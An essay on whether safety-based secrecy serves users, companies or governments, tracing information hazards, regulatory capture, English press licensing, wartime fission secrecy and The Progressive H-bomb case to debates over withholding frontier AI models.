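# Secrecy and gatekeeping in AI safety claims: whether restrictions serve users, companies or governments

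## What a safety restriction is and whom it can serve

AI companies and governments sometimes withhold a model, a research method or a test result from the public because they believe releasing it would do harm. A safety restriction is any limit on access that whoever imposes it defends on these grounds. The practice is much older than AI. English governments licensed printers, physicists held back papers on nuclear fission, and the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. In AI, most disputes concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. These disputes keep recurring because those who declare a model too dangerous to share usually own it and keep using it.

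A safety restriction can serve users, companies and governments at the same time. Suppose a company trains a model that finds exploitable flaws in software faster than programmers can repair them, and decides not to release it to the public. If the model is as good as the company claims, the decision protects everyone who runs that software, since criminals would otherwise have the same tool. The company also benefits, because investors and customers conclude that it is ahead of its rivals, and it can sell access at a premium to the few banks and software makers it trusts. Once officials accept that such a model is dangerous, they have grounds to demand a say in who gets it.

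### Forms of restriction

Safety restrictions differ in who imposes them and who still has access afterwards. Gatekeeping means deciding who may use or know something and who may not.

| Restriction | Who imposes it | Who keeps access |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model | The developer | The developer's own staff |
| Vetted access | The developer, or a government that approves users | Approved customers and partners |
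| Refusing certain requests | The developer, through training and filters | The developer, and sometimes approved users |
| Hiding methods or test results | The developer | Staff, and anyone the developer chooses to brief |
| Classification | A government | People with a security clearance and a need to know |
| Licensing | A government | Licence holders |

A company can withhold, vet, refuse and hide on its own authority, while classification and licensing require the state. The distinction is less clear in practice, because officials can pressure a developer to withhold a model and a developer can lobby for a licensing law. Every form of restriction also requires that someone still control what is being restricted. Nobody can recall a model's trained parameters once a developer has published them, because anyone can make copies.

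### Information hazards

The safety case for withholding knowledge rests on the idea of an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and catalogued. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The danger can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a general idea. A capable physicist who hears that fission could drive a bomb may not need a blueprint, and a demonstration that the bomb works helps even more. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which pointing out a potent way of doing harm raises the risk even if every detail is already in print, because an adversary would otherwise have countless options to search through.

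These distinctions determine what secrecy can achieve in AI. A model's parameters are data, which a developer can keep secret. The fact that a model can find serious flaws is an idea, which the developer reveals by announcing that it is withholding the model. Rivals learn that the goal is achievable, and attackers learn where to look. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression tends to backfire because an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A company that feared only the spread of the idea would say nothing, but its silence would leave the owners of flawed software without a warning, so a highly publicized announcement is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

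Bostrom's catalogue also includes hazards that most of the public has no reason to fear. In a "competitiveness hazard", a rival grows stronger by learning something. In an intellectual property hazard, the rival learns a firm's own know-how. An enemy hazard is the military counterpart. Anyone who hears that information is hazardous therefore has to ask who would be harmed, because a company may be right that publishing its training method would be hazardous even if the only harm would be to its own market share.

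Showing that information is hazardous does not settle what to do about it. Bostrom listed the harms information can cause and left others to weigh them against its benefits, but he thought that in many cases the best response is to do nothing, because societies still invest too little in gathering and spreading knowledge and because ignorance has dangers of its own. When partial information causes the problem, the remedy may be to provide more. He also observed that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who held that many insiders get their power mainly from access to secrets and so come to see publication as a threat to national security. Bostrom did not think this refuted the case for secrecy, since he believed that misuse of some future discoveries could cause an existential catastrophe. But he thought the best argument for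 unlimited openness might itself rest on an information hazard, because norms of truthfulness are fragile and each convenient exception weakens them.

### Why firms support rules that burden them

Economists have a more exact account of how special interests get the rules they want. In 1971 George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*) and works mainly for the industry's benefit. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a difference in stakes. If a rule costs ten million people a dollar each and brings one firm ten million dollars, the firm will push hard for it and almost no one will oppose it. Economists call the result regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the regulated industry, or part of it, against the public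 interest. This can happen without bribery, because industry has the experts, because officials move between government and company jobs, or because industry decides which problems reach the agenda.

Stigler's theory leaves open how such rules win public support. Bruce Yandle encountered this question in 1976, when he joined a US government council that reviewed proposed federal regulations. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled that he had expected to teach regulators some economics but found that companies did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared that the economists would succeed in getting rid of them. His explanation is named after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they objected to drink, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, did so because the laws shut down their competitors for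 a day.

Sixteen years later, Yandle refined the claim in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, arguing that a durable social regulation needs both groups, one to supply the moral argument and the other the money. He also noticed that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They support a ban on Sunday sales but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking. His best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, and so did eastern producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal, whose western competitors lost the advantage of selling cleaner coal. For Yandle, a rule suggests that bootleggers are at work if it prescribes a particular technology, treats newcomers more strictly or exempts existing firms.

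The strategy behind many such rules is raising rivals' costs, which means gaining an advantage from a burden that falls more heavily on competitors than on oneself. A firm can therefore profit from a rule that also restricts it. When US authorities restricted logging in the early 1990s to protect the northern spotted owl, the timber company Weyerhaeuser limited its own logging on 320,000 acres. The same protection closed more than five million acres of federal forest to other loggers, lumber prices rose sharply, and the company's first-quarter earnings rose 81 percent on the year before. Yandle, who took the figures from the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that Weyerhaeuser employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land other than its own. The company profited from the rule and had an interest in extending it, but that does not settle whether the owls needed the forest.

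The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" scheme to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. The scheme explains support for public rules, since a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's. But a company that withholds its own model imposes no compliance cost on anyone, and its more likely private gains are prestige, trade secrecy and the freedom to choose customers.

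Officials have interests too. Yandle concluded that the regulators he met were trying to avoid problems for themselves, such as making a mistake, having to enforce a complicated rule or annoying a legislator. An official who allows the release of a dangerous model will be criticised for years, while the users of a harmless model that is withheld may never learn what they missed. This gives officials a reason to favour restriction even if no company asks for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats capture by industry as only one of the problems with a central AI regulator, and urges careful thought about the regulator's own incentives.

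### When influence amounts to capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers brought it about. A law that a company lobbied for is therefore not capture if it benefits the public. People often use the word more loosely, for any rule that a company likes. The stricter test is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. In the paper's 17 interviews, experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, although preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews.

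Most of the experts in those interviews worried that industry would get weak regulation or none, and most did not think that US AI policy was captured yet. This complicates the idea that big companies use strict rules to protect themselves. The evidence is modest, because the interviews took place in January and February 2024 and the researchers invited nobody from the companies that develop general-purpose models. A 2026 study by the AI Accountability Lab points the same way. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* counted 249 instances of capture patterns in 100 articles about four AI policy events, and among the most common was the narrative that regulation stifles innovation. This count measures what people wrote about influence, which may differ from how much influence there was. Still, companies that want fewer rules clearly lobby too, and some of them accuse their opponents of capture. Wei and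 colleagues doubt that such accusations are sincere when they suit the accuser's business.

Thomas Metcalf thinks safety rules deserve particular suspicion. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), he argues that the field has enormous potential for capture, meaning that powerful organisations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. According to Dickinson, Metcalf gives three reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Dickinson writes that, as a result, lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the leading firms for it, and those firms recommend what they already do as "best practices", which competitors with other designs or less money will struggle to copy.

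The gap in knowledge seems to be the most serious of these points, because secrecy widens it. An outsider could measure the sulphur from a chimney, but nobody outside the company can test a withheld model unless the company or a government gives them access. The restriction therefore removes some of the evidence that would show whether it is needed.

Metcalf's argument supports caution about who writes the rules. Dickinson goes much further and would leave AI almost entirely to the general law of fraud, contract and injury. A government could also respond by hiring its own experts, one of the remedies Wei and colleagues recommend. *The case for a little AI regulation*, published by the technology newsletter Platformer during the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, pointed out that challengers to the big companies were also asking for government intervention. This suggests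 that rules can help others besides incumbents.

### Motive and danger

Take again the company with the flaw-finding model, and an outsider who wonders whether to believe it. The company's word is evidence only to the extent that the company would be less likely to give it if the danger were absent. In terms of probability, the odds that the danger is real after hearing the claim are the odds beforehand multiplied by

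P(claim | danger) / P(claim | no danger).

If the company would profit from the announcement and make it whether or not the danger is real, the likelihood ratio is one and the outsider has learned nothing. The danger is still as likely as it was before the announcement, and only other evidence, such as a test by someone with nothing to gain, can change the estimate. Yandle's theory gives another reason not to infer harmlessness from profit. He thought that self-interested groups, the "bootleggers", succeed best when they can attach themselves to a widespread public concern, as they did with alcohol. They gather around real problems at least as readily as invented ones.

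The opposite mistake is to treat proof of a danger as proof that the restriction is right. Air pollution was a real danger in the 1970s, but two of the wasteful rules that Yandle lists at the start of his first essay were meant to reduce it. Petrochemical plants had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, though a single target for the whole plant would have cleaned the air as much for far less money. Catalytic converters needed unleaded petrol, which cost more, so drivers trying to save money used leaded petrol, ruined the converters and polluted more than if carmakers had slightly modified the engines. A restriction on an AI model can go wrong in similar ways. It may come after attackers already have tools that do the same job, so that the marginal risk (the harm that release would add) is small. It may also keep the model from the people who would repair the flaws. Even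 when it is plainly right to keep the model from criminals, that doesn't settle whether the company should choose who gets it first.

### Six questions

These distinctions suggest what to ask about any particular restriction.

- What harm does the claimant describe? "This model can break into most hospital networks" is a claim that tests could refute. "This model is dangerous" is hardly a claim at all.
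- Who can check it? A finding that a critic has reproduced with full access deserves far more weight than one that rests on the developer's own staff.
- Who keeps access? If large customers get a model that independent researchers do not, the choice needs a reason beyond the danger itself.
- Does the restriction bind the claimant too? A developer that thinks a capability too dangerous for others may still use it to build its next product. Weyerhaeuser's owls are a reminder to compare the size of the burdens, since almost any rule binds its supporters a little.
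- What does it cost others? The costs include research that nobody can repeat, software that its owners cannot defend, and competitors who never enter the market.
- When does it end? The reason for withholding a flaw-finding model weakens once programmers have repaired the flaws or once comparable models are freely available. If the restriction has no date or condition for its removal, it can outlast the danger, and the people who benefit from it will have little reason to bring the matter up.

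## Licensing of the press in England, 1557 to 1695

The Stationers' Company was a London guild whose members printed, bound and sold books. From 1557 to 1695, with interruptions, English governments relied on the guild to help keep dangerous books out of print, and the guild relied on the government to keep competitors out of the book trade. In Yandle's terms, the bishops and ministers were the Baptists and the Stationers were the bootleggers.

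### The Stationers' charter

The Stationers' guild dated from 1403. Henry VIII did not grant the royal charter it requested in 1542, but Mary I granted one in 1557. In the preamble she complained of seditious and heretical books, which under a Catholic queen meant mainly Protestant ones. The most valuable clause barred everyone from printing for sale in England except members of the Stationers' Company and holders of a royal patent. The Company could also search houses for seditious or heretical books, according to Shakespeare Documented, an online archive of the Folger Shakespeare Library.

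The Company then set up its own system of ownership. A member who wanted to print a text got permission from the Company's wardens and entered the title in their register, and after that no other member could print it. The right never expired, and authors could not hold it because they did not belong to the Company. The wardens' permission settled only who owned a text. Official approval of the contents was separate, and at first few books had it.

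Historians disagree about what the Crown wanted in return. Some accept the preamble's explanation and see a bargain in which the Stationers got a monopoly in exchange for policing the press. The legal scholar Ronan Deazley collects the reasons for doubt in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (2008). Mary still had to issue a proclamation against heretical books a year later. Her Protestant successor, Elizabeth I, confirmed the charter in 1559 in almost the same words, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine. Of some 1,600 titles that the Stationers registered in the first fourteen years, only about fifty had an official licence. When Tudor governments wanted to suppress a particular book, they mostly used proclamations and treason laws. Several historians conclude that the Stationers sought the charter for ordinary business reasons and that the Crown treated them like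 any other trade, which would make heresy a smaller part of the motive than the charter's wording suggests.

### Milton against the Licensing Order

Control before publication grew stricter over the next eighty years. In 1637 the Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, issued a decree that divided books by subject among official licensers and threatened anyone who ran an unauthorised press with whipping and the pillory. The Company's officers carried out the searches. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and licensing collapsed with it. Parliament, at war with Charles I from 1642, brought licensing back in June 1643 and chose the licensers itself. Printers again had to enter their books in the Stationers' register, and the Company's officers could again search for unlicensed ones.

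John Milton, a poet who supported Parliament and had recently published an unlicensed defence of divorce, attacked the order in *Areopagitica* (1644). He first argued that the Greeks and Romans had punished blasphemous and libellous writings, but that the popes and the Inquisition had introduced the requirement to ask permission before publishing. In his view, a Protestant parliament was copying its enemies. He also thought that people become virtuous by choosing between good and evil, which they cannot do if someone has already removed the evil.

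Much of Milton's pamphlet questions whether licensing could work. He argued that bad ideas also spread through talk, songs and example, so a consistent government would have to license those too. He noted that a royalist newspaper still circulated in London every week despite the order. He thought a licenser's work was so tedious that no learned person would want it for long, so the ignorant or the greedy would end up judging learned books. Even a competent licenser would tend to pass only what people already believed, and Milton recalled visiting Galileo, whom the Inquisition had confined for his astronomy. He thought truth would win an open contest with falsehood. He also suspected that monopolists in the book trade had helped obtain the order for their own benefit.

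Milton would not have tolerated Catholicism, which he thought would destroy other religions and civil government if it could, or anything plainly impious or immoral. He wanted printers to register their names, and he was content for the authorities to burn books that turned out to be mischievous or libellous. Parliament kept the licensing order anyway, and a few years later Milton himself licensed a government newspaper.

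He proposed replacing control before publication with punishment after it. A licenser can block a book by withholding his signature, without any evidence of harm, and the public never learns what it has missed. To punish a book after publication, the state has to find the people responsible and make a case against them in court, and readers can meanwhile judge the text for themselves. But by then the book has had its effect. US courts have been especially suspicious of orders that forbid publication in advance, which American lawyers call prior restraints.

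### The Act of 1662

When the monarchy returned in 1660, people in the book trade immediately began competing for the job of policing it. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) describes a petition from printers who resented the booksellers' control of the Stationers' Company. They asked the king for a company of their own, arguing that this was the only way to prevent seditious and heretical books. The petition failed, and Parliament instead passed a law that largely revived the decree of 1637 and confirmed the privileges of the Stationers' Company.

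The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* describes the procedure. A bookseller with a manuscript on medicine first needed the approval of the Archbishop of Canterbury, the Bishop of London or someone they had appointed. Law books went to the senior judges, and books on history or politics to a Secretary of State. The licenser certified that the book contained nothing against the Christian faith or the government, and kept a copy so that nobody could alter the text afterwards. The bookseller also had to enter the title in the Stationers' register.

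He then needed a lawful printer. The Act let the number of master printers fall to twenty as existing ones died, not counting the royal and university printers. The archbishop and the bishop chose the successors. Each new printer gave a £300 bond that he would print only licensed books, and most printers could keep no more than two presses. A smith who forged ironwork for a press without first telling the Company faced a £5 fine.

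The Company's officers or a royal messenger could take a constable and search a printer's or bookseller's premises for illegal printing at any hour if they had grounds for suspicion. They needed a special royal or ministerial warrant to search the house of a peer or of anyone outside the trade. A printer who broke the law was barred from the trade for three years, and for life after a second offence. The courts could add fines, prison or corporal punishment.

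The same Act protected registered titles regardless of their content. Anyone who printed, imported or stitched a book whose title belonged to someone else forfeited the copies and owed six shillings and eightpence for each, half to the Crown and half to the owner if he sued in time. A Stationer who owned the title to a profitable schoolbook therefore had good reason to support the searches, even though nobody thought the book endangered the state.

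Roger L'Estrange, whom the king appointed Surveyor of the Press in 1663, thought the Company was the wrong body to trust. Its members produced and sold much of the illegal literature, so the Act required them, in his words, "to Punish Themselves". But L'Estrange, who decided which books were too dangerous to print, also had an interest of his own. In exchange for his services, the king gave him an exclusive licence to publish newsbooks, playbills and advertisements for quack medicines.

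### The case for licensing

Supporters of the Act could point to recent history. Charles II told the Commons in 1662 that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a major cause of the rebellion. His listeners had lived through years of civil war, the execution of his father and a period of military rule. If pamphlets had helped to bring that about, a few delayed or rejected books were a minor loss compared with another war.

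Supporters of licensing also had an answer to Milton's preference for punishment after publication. Robertson (2020), in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*, quotes a pamphlet of 1699 that compares dangerous writing to a contagion. Its author argued that penal laws take effect only after the infection has spread, while a licenser stops it at the source. This is a serious argument where the harm is large and irreversible, since imprisoning a printer does not end a rebellion. Some supporters were also willing to correct the system's abuses. In 1712 one proposed abolishing licensing fees, setting a time limit for licensers and giving Protestant dissenters a part in licensing their own theological books.

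The argument's weak point was its claim that pamphlets had caused the war. The strictest licensing decree, issued in 1637, had not prevented it. Printing boomed after royal authority had begun to collapse, so the pamphlets may have been as much a symptom of the conflict as a cause. But the king had not simply invented the danger, because his father's enemies had come to the same conclusion in 1643. Both sides knew from experience that an unlicensed press threatened whoever was in power, which is a narrower claim than that it threatened the public.

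### Locke and the end of the Act

Parliament had passed the Act for two years but kept renewing it until it lapsed in 1679. Parliament revived it in 1685, and it was due for another renewal in 1695. By then opposition had grown. In 1693 eleven members of the House of Lords protested that the Act left learning at the mercy of a "mercenary, and perhaps ignorant Licenser" and created monopolies. The same year Charles Blount published an adaptation of *Areopagitica*, and a petitioner put the cost of licensing at £20 to £40 a year for each bookseller or printer.

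In December 1694, the philosopher John Locke circulated his memorandum against the Act among his allies in Parliament. He objected that the Act's terms were so broad that those in power could ban whatever they disliked, perhaps even the theory that the Earth moves. He argued that people should be free to print what they were free to say, and should answer for either if they broke the law. He thought gagging a man in case he talked sedition made no more sense than tying his hands in case he became violent.

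Locke directed more of his anger at the Stationers. According to Deazley, he complained that they held a monopoly on the Latin classics and produced bad editions at excessive prices. He thought it absurd for anyone living to own the works of authors who had died before the invention of printing. For newer books, he suggested that ownership might end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing. His friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament, took up the cause in the Commons.

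The Commons voted in February 1695 not to renew the Act, and the Lords restored it. On 17 April the Commons approved eighteen reasons for refusing, which Clarke reported. By a rough count, twelve of them are about the book trade. The Company could register other people's work as its own, charged scholars extravagant prices for incorrect editions, and kept out better ones from abroad. Importers could go bankrupt, or see wet books rot, while they waited for a Stationer and a bishop's appointee to inspect a shipment. Other reasons describe rules that nobody could follow. For example, customs officers were not to open a packet of books before the inspectors arrived, but they could not know it held books until they opened it.

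Several of the Commons' reasons concern the abuse of power. The Act did not define an "offensive" book, and the Commons observed that if James II, the Catholic king who had lost his throne in 1688, were reigning, books against Catholicism would count as offensive. They objected to house searches at any hour and to punishments that depended on the judge. They saw no reason why one printer, John Streater, should have a personal exemption from the whole Act. Their first point was that the Act had failed at its stated purpose. It set no penalty of its own for seditious books, which the ordinary law could already punish, but imposed heavy penalties in matters that had nothing to do with Church or state.

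In their stated reasons, the Commons never argued that a free press is good in itself. The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay noticed this, and many later scholars have concluded that press freedom arrived almost by accident. Deazley likewise thinks that the reasons, like Locke's memorandum, had little to do with freedom of speech. Robertson disagrees. He traces the passage about offensive books to Locke and cites a member who reported in 1694 that one side of the House opposed "any restraint of the press". Both views have some merit. The Commons wrote their reasons to persuade the Lords, who wanted to keep the Act, and complaints about rotting books were more likely to persuade them than an attack on censorship. The stated reasons are therefore an uncertain guide to the Commons' motives, but they do suggest that the commercial privileges had become the easiest part of the system to attack.

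### After 1695

The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired on 3 May 1695. Within months a Secretary of State complained that London swarmed with seditious pamphlets. By 1709 the city had a daily newspaper, an evening paper and 17 others published two or three times a week. In the main catalogue of early English printing, Robertson counted an average of 1,749 titles a year for 1691 to 1694, and 3,001 in 1715. War and frequent elections also increased the demand for print, and the number of titles fell when Parliament made elections rarer in 1716. But it stayed well above its usual pre-1695 level.

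Writers could now publish without prior approval, but they could still be punished afterward, sometimes severely. The government made more use of the law of seditious libel, which made it a crime to publish attacks on the government or its officers. In 1697 a Middlesex grand jury made an accusation against one of Locke's books, though he escaped punishment. In 1720 the authorities executed John Matthews, a nineteen-year-old apprentice, for printing a pamphlet in support of the exiled Stuarts. Parliament also taxed newspapers from 1712. Even so, control had become harder. In May 1695 the government's lawyers advised that officials could no longer search for presses under a general warrant and needed sworn information about a particular case. Attempts to revive licensing failed. Even John Oldmixon, who in 1714 wanted harsher treatment of the government's opponents, opposed licensing because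 the state could find and punish offending publishers, and because one pamphlet often undid the effect of another.

The government still had the criminal law, but the Stationers had lost the legal basis of their monopoly, and they lobbied Parliament to restore it. In March 1695, Clarke and another friend had already written to Locke that defenders of the old Act were talking about property, because that was a popular word and "Licenser is not". After efforts to revive licensing failed, the booksellers increasingly argued that authors and learning would suffer if anyone could reprint a book.

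The London booksellers got part of what they wanted in the Statute of Anne of 1710, the first British copyright law. It protected new books for fourteen years, with another fourteen if the author was still alive, and books already in print for twenty-one. Owners still had to enter their titles in the Stationers' register if they wanted to sue for the law's penalties. But authors could now own their work, and no official had to approve it. The booksellers continued to claim that they owned their older titles forever, until the House of Lords ruled against them in 1774.

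## Withholding science: fission, the hydrogen bomb and bird flu

Milton and Locke wanted the state to punish harmful books after publication instead of licensing them beforehand. That remedy is much weaker for a scientific result that could help someone build a weapon, because punishing the author doesn't make anyone forget the result. Scientists and governments have therefore tried to keep some findings out of print. American physicists withheld their own work on nuclear fission in 1940, a US judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, and a US advisory board tried to keep parts of two bird flu papers from being published in 2011.

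### The physicists' pact, 1939 to 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he thought of the chain reaction, in which particles from one atomic nucleus set off changes in others, and saw that it might power a bomb. He persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Britain's leading physicists responded coolly. They thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions Szilard then had in mind, and they suspected he was after money because he took out patents.

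In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that other scientists had split uranium atoms, a process called fission. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

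In March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued the case again, and Fermi agreed to follow the majority. He asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay papers that the Columbia group had just submitted. Szilard and his friends then proposed a pact to physicists abroad. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

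Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the team found it hard to believe that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If a rival published first, they might also lose the credit and the money they needed for research on nuclear power. A news report had wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with making their latest discovery first, so it looked as if the secret was already out. They published their next result in April 1939, and it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and both countries then started official research programmes. Weart thinks the pact nearly succeeded.

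Szilard tried again in 1940, when Europe was at war and the United States was still neutral. The US Army and Navy had provided $6,000 for graphite and uranium, according to Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. But when Szilard asked for help with secrecy, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard held back one of his own papers and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, the particles that carry the chain reaction. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping that figure secret too, but the senior physicist at Columbia eventually asked him to comply.

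A voluntary system withholds only what its members recognise as dangerous. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a result from two Berkeley physicists who had not noticed its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and offered to have a committee screen papers on fission. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. It passed harmless papers and sent sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised that the sensitive papers would eventually appear with their original dates.

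### What the graphite secret achieved

The graphite figure is the best-known evidence that the censorship worked. Anderson and Fermi had found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it promising for a nuclear reactor. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thought that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

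In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) concluded instead from the German wartime reports that Bothe's graphite really was unsuitable, because it contained more boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons, than any graphite Fermi had considered. The Americans later found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania and took over a manufacturer's production capacity to make graphite from it. Germany had no comparable source and was severely short of coke, which it needed for both graphite and steel. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew that Bothe's sample had been impure but thought it practically impossible to make purer graphite in quantity. It also doubted that nuclear research would produce results in time to affect the war.

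An American paper in the spring of 1940 would still have given the Germans some information months before Bothe's experiment, and might have led them to look for better graphite. But Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, had already predicted the value that Fermi measured, and another German physicist identified the boron problem in April 1941. Secrecy probably deprived Germany of a useful hint, but the evidence that it prevented a German reactor is weak, because the shortages would have remained.

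The secret may have misled friends as well. Joliot's collaborators fled to Britain in 1940 and continued to favour heavy water. The British followed their lead and thought graphite an unlikely choice. Weart notes that the American figure could have changed their approach too.

Scientists early in their careers had the most to lose. Szilard told the government committee on uranium that a physicist who had not yet made a name should not have to give up publication without compensation, and he suggested a fund to supplement salaries. The committee stayed almost inactive. Breit's promise of dated publication protected a scientist's claim to have been first but could not help someone who needed published work to get a job in the meantime.

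### *The Progressive* and the born-secret rule

After the war Congress replaced the physicists' voluntary system with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made a whole subject secret in advance. Ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. In its current form the Act covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Such information is "born secret", even if the person who arrives at it alone has never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

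A rule like this conflicts with the American tradition against prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of a free press was mainly meant to prevent such restraints. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and lawyers have treated his words as the test since.

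The government claimed to meet this test in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and worked from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy saw a draft and offered to rewrite the article without the secret parts. The editors refused, and the government went to court.

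In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide and accepted that much of it was in the public domain, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would violate the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any freedoms left. This resembles the defence of licensing as a barrier against contagion, and it has the same weakness. When the imagined harm is large enough, even a slight chance of it seems to justify the restriction, so the case for restriction depends almost entirely on how likely the harm is.

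Secrecy made this likelihood hard to contest. The government filed much of its technical evidence under seal. The magazine's lawyers could read it if they obtained clearances, but could not discuss it with Morland or the editors, who had declined clearances because these would have bound them to silence. Officials also censored parts of the defence's filings. Morland, who knew best where each idea in the article had come from, therefore could not answer the government's experts in detail.

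More evidence emerged that the secret was public. Several scientists at a government-funded laboratory said that the article's main ideas were already in print. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a revealing weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs. The government replied that it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren left the injunction in place.

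In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher in California, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, only days after an appeals court had heard arguments, because the injunction no longer protected anything. *The Progressive* published the article in November. By withdrawing, the government avoided a ruling on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, and the rule is still law.

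Nobody has publicly traced another country's bomb to the article, though such a link would be hard to detect. The court never settled the main dispute, which was how much risk the article added.

### Could AI research be born secret?

Some people who fear catastrophe from AI want a similar law for AI research. *Governing AI R&D*, by Alex Mark and Aaron Scher (2025), gives the fullest legal analysis of the idea. Both men think restriction is sound policy, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. Their account of the legal obstacles is therefore more convincing than the same account would be from opponents of restriction.

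They conclude that no US agency currently has authority to classify sensitive AI research in this way. The government can keep its own information secret and impose secrecy orders on patents, but a rule covering all researchers would need a new act of Congress. Recent Supreme Court decisions make this especially clear, because they require Congress to clearly authorize a power of great political and economic importance before an agency claims it.

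Even with such a law, the government would have to overcome the presumption against prior restraint. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic research on AI as speech, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. They think a model's trained parameters are less likely to qualify, because they instruct a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas. Classifying information would create a constitutional conflict only when the government tried to enforce the classification, and officials would then need hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In the nuclear case, they could point to what atomic bombs had done. In September 2025, Mark and Scher found no comparable demonstration for AI, and no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

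*The Progressive* is the only case in which a court has directly addressed born secrecy, but it gives them little support. A single trial judge decided it, no higher court reviewed it, and it does not bind other courts. They think a licensing system for releasing models would be easier to defend, provided it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and required the government to justify any refusal.

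The practical comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak. Someone who understands how a bomb works still needs material that is very hard to get, so secrecy was only one of several barriers. An AI researcher can send a method to thousands of people who already own computers, and Mark and Scher concede that enforcement would be extremely difficult. They suggest that secrecy may have indirectly helped limit nuclear weapons to nine countries, but the scarcity of the material could explain much of that. They also quote a US government history that repeats the older account of the German graphite mistake, an account Park and colleagues had already challenged.

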